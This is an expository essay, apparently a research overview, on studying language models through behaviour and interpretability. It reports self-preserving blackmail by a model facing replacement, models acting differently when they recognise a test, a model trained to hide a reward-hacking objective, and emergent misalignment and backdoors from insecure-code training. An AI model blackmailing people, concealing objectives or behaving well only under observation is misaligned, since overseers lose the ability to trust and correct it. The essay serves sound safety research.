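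Benchmarks contribute little to a catalogue of model behaviour because they measure how well a model performs a task without showing how it does so. OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-2, one of the company's early models, would write a summary if they added "TL;DR" after an article. Holtzman and colleagues point out that no benchmark could have revealed this, because someone had to read the model's output and notice the pattern.

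A known behaviour also gives people who look inside a model something to explain. Researchers noticed, for example, that transformers could copy from their input. Others then found attention components that do the copying, and this led them to components that continue more abstract patterns.

Holtzman and colleagues doubt that we could learn how ChatGPT writes short stories from its weights, since nobody can yet explain how anyone or anything writes one. That is a good reason to start with behaviour, but behaviour alone can miss differences in how networks work. The first section's two networks for "exactly one of the two is 1" work differently, but their entries in the catalogue would be identical.

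### Predicting mistakes from the training objective

Biologists can predict some of an animal's abilities from the problems it has to solve. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds and retrieves them months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which relies much less on stored seeds.

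A language model spends most of its training predicting text from the internet. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model would therefore do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where how likely the answer is should make no difference.

One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The steps are the same whatever the message means. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, correctly decoded 51 per cent of messages that were probable sequences of words, but only 13 per cent of those that were improbable.

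A calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a model decodes imperfectly, and the evidence from the coded letters favours the right sentence over a wrong one by 100 to 1. If the wrong sentence is 1,000 times more common in ordinary text, a model that weighs both kinds of evidence will favour the wrong sentence by 10 to 1. A program that just shifts the letters back would never make this mistake.

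GPT-4's errors fit this account. When given the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is wrong but good English. It decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times more common on the internet.

McCoy and colleagues found similar effects when they varied the task or the input:

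| What varies | Task for GPT-4 | Accuracy, likely or common case | Accuracy, unlikely or rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Decoding a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| The task | Translating into Pig Latin, a word game | 42% | 23% |
| The input | Encoding sentences with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

OpenAI then released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave an early version some of the same tests. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely.

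The effect of a task's rarity had shrunk. When asked to form acronyms, o1 got 100 per cent right using the first letter of each word and 99.9 per cent right using the second letter, a much rarer request. But it used far more tokens on the rarer version. A difference in accuracy reappeared on harder problems. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

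GPT-4 and o1 are long out of date, so we can't infer from their scores how often a current model would fail. The method is still useful because it requires no knowledge of the weights and produced predictions that experiments could have refuted. It also explains the improvement in o1, whose training rewarded correct reasoning as well as likely text.

But the method predicts which of two problems will be harder, not what the model will write. It also depends on knowing how the company trained the model, and OpenAI has not published exactly how o1 works. Several stages of training may also push a model's behaviour in different directions, and the method doesn't show which influence will be strongest.

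### A few factors behind many scores

Researchers can also start from the scores of many models, rather than from their training, and look for patterns. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 on one test and 30, 50 and 70 on another. Each model's second score is 10 points higher than its first, so one number per model is enough to reproduce both. Researchers can use principal component analysis to look for such numbers in larger tables of scores. It finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the combination that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

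Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in scores, and the first three together for about 97 per cent. The first component was roughly an average of all the scores, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming.

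They then used these components to predict how a model would do on other tasks:

log(E/(1 − E)) = b1S1 + b2S2 + b3S3 + c

E is the model's error rate on the new task, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. S1, S2 and S3 are its scores on the three components, and the other letters are constants fitted to models that have already done the task. Using data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, this approach accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. Unlike ordinary scaling laws, it can combine data from different developers' models and doesn't require knowing how much computing went into them.

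The pattern also appears in newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The figure depends on the choice of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent on only five tests, but also finds almost no correlation between one programming test and one test of difficult general knowledge.

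The main analysis in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used twelve benchmarks from a July 2026 leaderboard, including four based on paid professional work or tasks that require an agent. Among the 96 model versions with scores on all twelve, the first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation in scores.

Much of this common factor may reflect progress over time. Among children of different ages, shoe size, vocabulary and running speed rise together, but no single ability produces all three. Zhu found that a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of the date reduced that factor's share of the variation the tests have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent.

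Zhu also tested whether the four professional benchmarks measure something separate from general ability. They did not form a factor of their own, but three factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than one factor did. The improvement equalled about 4 per cent of the variance in the scores, and when Zhu used a different type of prediction method, one factor predicted better than three. So one number predicts a lot about a current model's scores, and whether more numbers help depends on the method.

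These factors are the kind of summary variables an effective theory needs, but they only summarise differences between models. Two models with the same overall score can fail on different questions, and the factors don't explain why either fails.

### Preferences and personality

Many people summarise a model's behaviour in psychological terms, saying that it wants to please or is cautious. This is Dennett's intentional stance, and researchers can test whether it yields correct predictions.

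The best results concern preferences. Researchers ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the model usually chooses the outcome with the higher number. This works only if the choices are consistent, because no set of utilities fits a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it works, 50 utilities would be enough to predict the choice in all 1,225 pairs that 50 outcomes form.

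*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models have fewer circular preferences and that utilities describe their choices more accurately. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven recent models and four subjects (religion, animals, countries and policy). The utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of choices on pairs the researchers had held back. The lowest result for any model on any subject was 88.9 per cent, while guessing would give 50 per cent.

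That is strong evidence that the models' stated choices follow a pattern, but the researchers tested the utilities on more questions of the same type. As its title indicates, the paper then argues that the preferences fail to act as incentives.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether the preferences models express in answer to direct questions carry over to games. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, equality and the environment. They then used these estimates to predict the outcomes of the last round of several games, when no player has to plan ahead. The predictions differed from the actual outcomes, most consistently for the model's own payoff. For partners' payoffs and the environment, the difference depended on the game and the model.

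Personality questionnaires have fared worse. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models standard questionnaires on self-control and the "Big Five" personality traits, which include agreeableness and extraversion. They compared the answers with the models' behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. One task was a card game in which a model could take larger or smaller risks. In another, the model answered a moral dilemma and then saw a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

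Only about 24 per cent of the links between a personality trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction that research on people would suggest, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had almost no effect on how often it gave in to the user.

The questionnaires may still measure something. Han and colleagues found many more significant links than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance at the usual threshold. A model's answers may be related to its behaviour differently from a person's. Only the largest Qwen model matched the human direction clearly more often than chance, doing so 82 per cent of the time. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that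 models' personality scores are fairly stable and differ between models, but that nobody has shown they mean what the same scores would mean for a person.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) gives a reason why descriptions of a model's behaviour in artificial scenarios may not apply elsewhere. It compares a model in such a scenario to an actor. When an actor's character betrays a friend on stage, the performance doesn't reveal what the actor wants or predict how the actor will behave at home.

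Psychological terms can still be a convenient summary when many behaviours change together, as when training on insecure code made a model give harmful advice on other subjects. The evidence supports using these terms to predict a model's behaviour in situations much like those already tested. Using them elsewhere requires testing them there first.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000, a developer who tests it on 1,000 prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous answers. If users then send it a million prompts, it will give about 100.

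Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a test that the model passes. The software that runs a model usually picks tokens partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one the next time. They estimated the probability that each prompt would cause a failure, instead of recording whether it did. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but the highest ones followed a pattern that they could extrapolate.

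To see how this works, rank the prompts by their probability of causing a failure and write each probability as a power of ten:

| Prompt | Probability of failure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 | 10^−9 | Measured |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 10^−6 | Measured |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 10^−4 | Forecast |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 10^−2.7, or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |

In this invented example, the size of the exponent falls by a third each time the number of prompts rises tenfold, from 9 to 6, then to 4 and about 2.7. Jones and colleagues fitted this kind of rule to the ten highest probabilities in a test and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. The mathematical theory of extreme values, which also covers rare floods, gives reasons to expect such a pattern in many cases.

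They tried this on several Claude models with prompts asking for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86 per cent of cases. Across a wider range of tests, the figure was 72 per cent. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model seem safer than it is.

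Rare failures also become likely over enough prompts. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent, although no single prompt would look suspicious.

The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, but people who want to misuse a model will change their prompts until something works. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the number of prompts in the test, while popular models receive billions of prompts a day.

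Developers can instead search for prompts that cause a failure. However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that one such method often finds no prompt that produces the rarest outputs, and then estimates their probability as zero.

### Models that recognise a test

Holtzman and colleagues listed the lack of observer effects as one advantage of studying language models. A person may act differently when a psychologist is watching, but a model computes the same probabilities for the same text, no matter who sends it or why. They added that the text itself might contain clues to what the experimenter expects.

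Clues that a prompt is a test have become a serious problem, because test prompts are rarely identical to what real users would write. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models records of conversations and, as *Lessons from a Chimp* describes, asked whether each came from an evaluation. Given one record from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the first as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the people in the study and 50 per cent for guessing.

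A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in one, and Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports a large difference. In an invented scenario, Claude Opus 4 was managing a company's email and learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

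The researchers did not control which of these the model wrote, so something else could have caused part of the difference. A model's statements about its situation may also be a poor guide to what affected its answer. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that good behaviour in a test will continue outside it. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because the model could recognise those too.

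### An audit for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could discover an objective that a model had learned to conceal. They trained a Claude model to exploit flaws in reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 such flaws. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it began to exploit others that this training had not covered. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing when asked.

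Four teams who didn't know the objective had three days to investigate the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it.

This is good evidence that behaviour alone can miss something important, but it doesn't show that the successful teams succeeded because they studied the weights. The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and the successful teams got important clues by searching the data. Those teams also used unusual prompts and tools for finding features in the model's activations. With only one team in the restricted group, luck or skill could also explain part of the result.

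A later benchmark, *AuditBench* (2026), allows comparisons on a larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and don't disclose it when asked directly. An AI agent investigated the models using different sets of tools. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used only the model's replies, especially those that generated a wide variety of prompts. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model, so a model that acquired a hidden objective by accident could be easier or harder to investigate than any in the benchmark.

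Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant a behaviour that no feasible amount of testing would detect.

### What behaviour can and cannot establish

Studying a model's behaviour is most useful for prediction. Researchers can estimate how often it will answer familiar kinds of questions correctly, and sometimes which questions will be hardest.

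Studying behaviour alone provides part of an explanation. The training objective explains why GPT-4 was worse at decoding unlikely messages. This answers a question at Marr's computational level, but it doesn't identify the step inside the model where decoding went wrong.

Studying behaviour also gives developers a good deal of control. They make models more helpful by training them on examples of good answers, without working out what each weight does, and then test whether the answers have improved. But they can miss side effects that they didn't think to test for. A test can also mislead, since anyone who had checked only the questionnaire for Han and colleagues' agreeable models would have thought that the instruction had worked.

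Behavioural study can provide a guarantee only where the set of possible prompts is small enough to test completely, as with Llama's two-digit sums. A security officer can sometimes get a guarantee by restricting an agent's permissions instead. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, whatever its weights are, unless it can exploit a flaw in the restriction.

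## Descriptions between the weights and the behaviour

Most neurons, the hidden units in a language model's feed-forward layers, are poor units for describing the model at a level between the single weight and the whole, though they are the obvious candidate. Researchers have spent several years looking for better ones.

### Why single neurons are poor units

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that researchers first found neurons with a clear meaning in networks that recognise pictures, such as a car detector that checks for wheels below the car. They later found a few such neurons in language models, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

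The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. In the invented example below, a model uses two activations to represent three concepts:

| Concept | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Football | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Anger | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first activation changes for all three concepts, so it doesn't stand for any one of them. But each concept has its own direction, and anyone who knows the directions can tell the concepts apart. To score a concept, they multiply each activation by the number in the same column of that concept's row, add the results and treat a negative total as 0. When only "French" is present, the scores are 1 for French and 0 for the other two.

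This works only if few concepts are present at once. When French and football are both present, each scores 0.5 instead of 1. If all three concepts are present, the activations add up to zero, the same as if none were. Real models have thousands of activations per token and most text has nothing to do with most concepts, so a model can pack in many directions with little interference.

### Finding a direction for a known concept

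The easiest way to find a direction is to train a probe. A researcher collects activations from texts that do and don't involve a concept, then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that, for each list of activations x, w·x + b is positive for one group and negative for the other. Here w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

A probe detects only what the researcher thought to label. It can also detect information that the model contains but never uses. Researchers therefore check a direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs, or removing it, and seeing whether the model's answers change.

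Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) built a general method from these ideas in *Representation Engineering*. To find a direction for honesty, they told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, recorded its activations in both cases and took the main direction in which the activations differed. They could then use that direction to score new text or to push the model towards honesty. The method doesn't require understanding any weight or knowing how the model computes the pattern.

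### A board inside a model of moves

Othello-GPT, the model trained only on lists of legal moves, is the best-known test of whether such a pattern can be a real summary variable. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model and reported that its top prediction was an illegal move about 0.01 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. This copy still made legal moves in those games almost every time, so it couldn't simply have memorised them.

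Li and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. Their best probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent on a model with random weights. Linear probes did badly at first, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that they work well when trained to distinguish "mine" from "my opponent's" instead of "black" from "white". The model plays both sides in turn, so it represents the board from the point of view of whoever is about to move.

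The interventions are the more important evidence. Li and colleagues changed the activations so that one piece appeared to belong to the other player, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. The method worked just as well for positions that no legal game could produce and that the model had never seen in training. The model was therefore using its record of the board to predict moves.

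*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) raises the objection that Krakauer and colleagues cite. It found that the model computes the state of the board using many narrow rules. One rule might apply only if a player has just moved to a particular square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. It found no sign of the short general procedure that a programmer would write.

This is a good objection to saying that the model understands Othello as a person does, but it hardly affects the board's role as a summary variable. The rules describe how the model works out the board from the moves, and the interventions show that it then uses the board to choose its next move. The second step can have a simple description even if the first doesn't. When the narrow rules produce a mistaken board, however, someone predicting the next move needs to know the board the model has recorded, mistakes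 included.

### Finding features that nobody has named

Researchers knew that Othello has a board, but they have no list of the concepts in a general language model. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that searches for directions without labels. Training one involves five steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations x at one layer.
2. Turn each x into a much longer list of feature activations, f = relu(W₁x + b₁).
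3. Rebuild the original activations from that list, x̂ = W₂f + b₂. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and all of these directions have length 1.
4. Adjust W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make the loss below as small as possible.
5. Collect the texts on which each feature is most active, and have a person or another language model suggest a label.

The loss has two parts:

L = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

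The squared difference between x and x̂ measures how badly the features reproduce the activations. The rest of the loss is a sparsity penalty, which increases with every active feature, and the constant λ sets how strong the penalty is.

The football pattern from the table shows why the penalty helps. A network with one feature pointing left and one pointing up could rebuild (−0.5, 0.87) exactly, with activations of 0.5 and 0.87 and a penalty of 1.37λ. A single feature pointing in the football direction can rebuild it with a penalty of only λ. Training therefore tends to give each recurring pattern its own feature.

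The penalty also distorts the result. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the football feature's activation is 0.95, although the correct value is 1. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction, and the method does not determine the right compromise.

Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One responded to hesitation, literal or figurative, and another to kinds of music that express discontent. When researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, 30 million would be about 3 per cent of them.

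### One answer traced step by step

A list of features does not show how they interact. To study this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a related kind of network called a transcoder. It predicts the feed-forward layers' output from their input, so its features can take the place of the model's neurons. The researchers can then draw an attribution graph for a particular prompt, which shows how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

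*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model, using 30 million features. In one example, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out the state and then the capital, or memorised a similar sentence.

According to the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features. The word "capital" activated features that push the model to name a capital city. Together, the two groups activated features that promote the word "Austin".

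The graph describes the replacement features, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model:

- Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. The model then named the capitals of other states.
- Suppressing the features for naming a capital led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.
- Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento".

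So the model did take the intermediate step through Texas. It also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", and both routes contributed to the answer. Someone who saw only the answer could not have known that there were two routes.

The same method revealed that the model plans rhymes in advance. When asked to continue a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it had written any of the next line. Suppressing "rabbit" made it write a line that ended in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

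These are some of the most detailed explanations of a commercial model, but they leave a lot out. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from those successes. Even for these, they say their accounts cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Part of the remainder exists because the features don't reproduce the model's computation exactly. Ameisen and colleagues tested their best transcoder for a small 18-layer model on prompts that the model got right without being very confident. The version built from features chose the same next token only 50 per cent of the time. For a single prompt, the researchers add "error nodes", corrections that restore the original output but that nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model,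 so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why.

Another difficulty is that the graph for a short prompt can have millions of links. Keeping only the most influential parts removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by around 20 per cent, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links remain. A researcher then typically spends an hour or two grouping these nodes by hand into a diagram like the one for Dallas.

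This is explanation in the sense used in the earlier section on understanding, because the researchers identified what made the difference and then changed it. But it is far from a guarantee of safety. Lindsey and colleagues accept that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only weak evidence that it is safe, because they could easily have missed a problem.

### A small set of words behind multi-step answers

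Each prompt needs its own attribution graph. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and looks for more general patterns that make it more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later.

Let h be a token's list of activations at some layer, and let h′ be the corresponding list at the final layer, for the same token or a later one. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in each entry of h would change each entry of h′, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

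J = average of ∂h′/∂h

Multiplying a list of activations by J estimates the activations' usual effect on the final layer. The model's output step turns this estimate into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a readable list of what the model is disposed to say. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for J. They call the set of patterns it picks out the J-space.

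When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

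About 25 of the J-space's word directions are active at once, and they account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations. To find out whether this small part matters more than the rest, Gurnee and colleagues used a separate method to measure the model's whole pattern for a concept, split the pattern into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each on its own. They did this in two experiments, one where the model had to name an item it had thought of and one where it had to answer a two-step question.

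| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five words | Two-step answer changed as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the pattern | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder of the pattern | 5% | 28% |

The remainder made up more than four-fifths of the pattern in both experiments. Its effect on two-step answers fell from 28 to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the swapped concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

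Other behaviour hardly depends on the J-space. After the model read a passage in Spanish, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made it say that the passage was in French and name Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Removing the ten strongest word directions for each token, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely changed scores on multiple-choice exams.

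For multi-step answers, a few dozen active words come close to being the summary variables that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, but other details of the model's state still affect the answer. Nearly a third of the two-step swaps failed, and the same kind of swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials when Gurnee and colleagues tried it on 16 sorts of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and some of its lists make no sense. The researchers also can't yet predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

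In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who led the work on the modular-addition network and now runs a team at Google DeepMind, describes a partial replication on an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Several effects appeared but were weaker. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of mistakes or because the model is less capable. On two-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so that test did not support the original finding. Nanda is convinced that models have some working memory of this kind, but not of every detail in the original paper.

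The lens may help with models that recognise a test. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the scenario where a model can blackmail an executive. The model never did so, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it wrote anything. When researchers removed the directions for words like these, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Nanda warns that the intervention might work partly by stopping the model from writing such words in its answer. If the result holds up, it shows something testers couldn't have learned from the model's good behaviour.

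### Insecure code and the persona feature

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) first reported that training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly on other subjects. Their paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, uses "emergent" to mean that the training didn't aim at this broad change. The term doesn't refer to the model's size.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. They then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

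Comparisons with other training data narrowed down the cause:

| Training data | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, flaw not mentioned | Misaligned answers about 20% of the time |
| Insecure code that the user requested for a security class | Almost none |
| Secure code | Almost none |

The requested code was just as insecure, so insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause misalignment. The assistant also had to seem to be deceiving the user. In a further experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a trigger phrase. The resulting model often gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present, but did so less than 0.1 per cent of the time without it.

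These results suggest that training strengthened a general character, that of an assistant that would quietly sabotage someone's code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations, looked for features that became more active after the harmful training, and steered the model with each one.

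The feature with the strongest effect was one the researchers called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the retrained model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour removed most of the misalignment.

If this feature screens off the weights, two models with the same persona activity on a prompt will be equally likely to give a misaligned answer, even if their weights differ.

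In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction for misalignment from one retrained Qwen model. Removing the same direction from models retrained on different harmful data also made them much less misaligned. The weight changes differed from model to model, but one direction accounted for much of their effect. A quite different tool, the Jacobian lens, showed "secretly" and "fraud" in the J-space of a model that Anthropic had trained to sabotage code. These words appeared at the start of the model's answers to ordinary coding requests and were absent from an unmodified model.

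But the screening off is only partial. Wang and colleagues found several other features that also affected misalignment, including some linked to sarcasm, and the mixture depended on the training data. None of the experiments tested whether knowing the weights would improve a prediction based on all of these features. The trigger phrase raises a harder problem, because the weights determine which prompts activate the persona. If a model gives hostile answers when a prompt contains a particular phrase, someone who measured the feature on ordinary prompts would probably see nothing unusual.

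The persona feature is therefore a good effective theory of a tendency. It explains why training on code affects answers about politics, which a list of changed weights would not make clear, and developers can monitor and suppress it. But it doesn't specify every situation in which the tendency will appear.

### Starting from the top or from the bottom

These methods are at the centre of a dispute about how to study models. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability has had more than a decade of talent and money and that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". They list methods that looked promising and then disappointed:

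- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly drove a network's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different collection of text it responded to others.
- It took researchers months to find the components that Chinchilla uses for one task, and those components explained less when the format of the task changed slightly.

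Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from high-level properties instead, as in representation engineering. Hendrycks helped to write the paper that introduced that method.

Their strongest evidence comes from researchers who had worked on sparse autoencoders themselves. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team, which included Nanda, published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' messages. An ordinary linear probe did this almost perfectly, even on messages unlike those in the training data. Probes restricted to a few sparse autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar messages. The team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, it also turned away from the goal of fully reverse-engineering models. It now prefers problems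 on which it can measure progress, and the simplest method that solves them.

Amodei defends the more ambitious programme. He compares its goal to a medical scan that would reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power, and in April 2025 he said he would bet on reaching it within five to ten years. Anthropic's target was to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei's main argument is that asking a deceptive model whether it is deceptive is unreliable. As evidence of progress, he cites the hidden-objective audit, in which some of the successful teams used interpretability tools. He also has a stake, since Anthropic has made this research central to its work.

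Lindsey and colleagues reply more specifically to the top-down approach, arguing that a probe can test a guess with little effort, but somebody has to make the guess first, which may be harder. When they examined the model from that audit, they expected features for the flaws it exploited to become active when the flaws were relevant, but those features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant.

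DeepMind's result is consistent with this reply. People can name and label harmful intent in advance, which is ideal for a probe. OpenAI's researchers, however, had no label for the toxic persona until they found it with a sparse autoencoder. Steering with a single direction was then enough to change the model's behaviour.

"Roughly nonexistent" was too harsh even in May 2025, and it is harder to defend now. The scepticism about complete explanations has held up better. Anthropic's own workspace research describes its lens as an imperfect tool that probably captures only part of the structure it is meant to find. With 2027 less than three months away, such a tool is still far from reliably detecting most problems.

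Nanda has recently taken a view between these two positions. He calls sparse autoencoders "useful and great but somewhat limited and flawed" and expects much the same of the Jacobian lens. He would use the lens early in an investigation to find possible explanations for a model's odd behaviour, then confirm them by other methods, because he expects many false alarms. Producing a lens does at least take little compute. His team made one for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight chips, though they did not check it thoroughly.

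### Taking the parameters apart

Features describe a model's activations, but they don't show which parts of the weights carry out the computation. Some researchers have therefore tried to divide the parameters themselves into meaningful parts. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed writing the full list of parameters as a sum of several lists of the same length, called components.

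The eight-parameter network from the first section shows the idea:

(1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2) = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, −1, 0, −2)

The component (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) counts the inputs that are on. The component (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, −1, 0, −2) cancels the count when both are on. If at most one input is on, the network gives the right answer without the cancelling component.

A list of eight numbers can be written as the sum of two lists in countless ways, so the method needs criteria for choosing among them. The components must add up exactly to the original parameters. As few components as possible should be necessary for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

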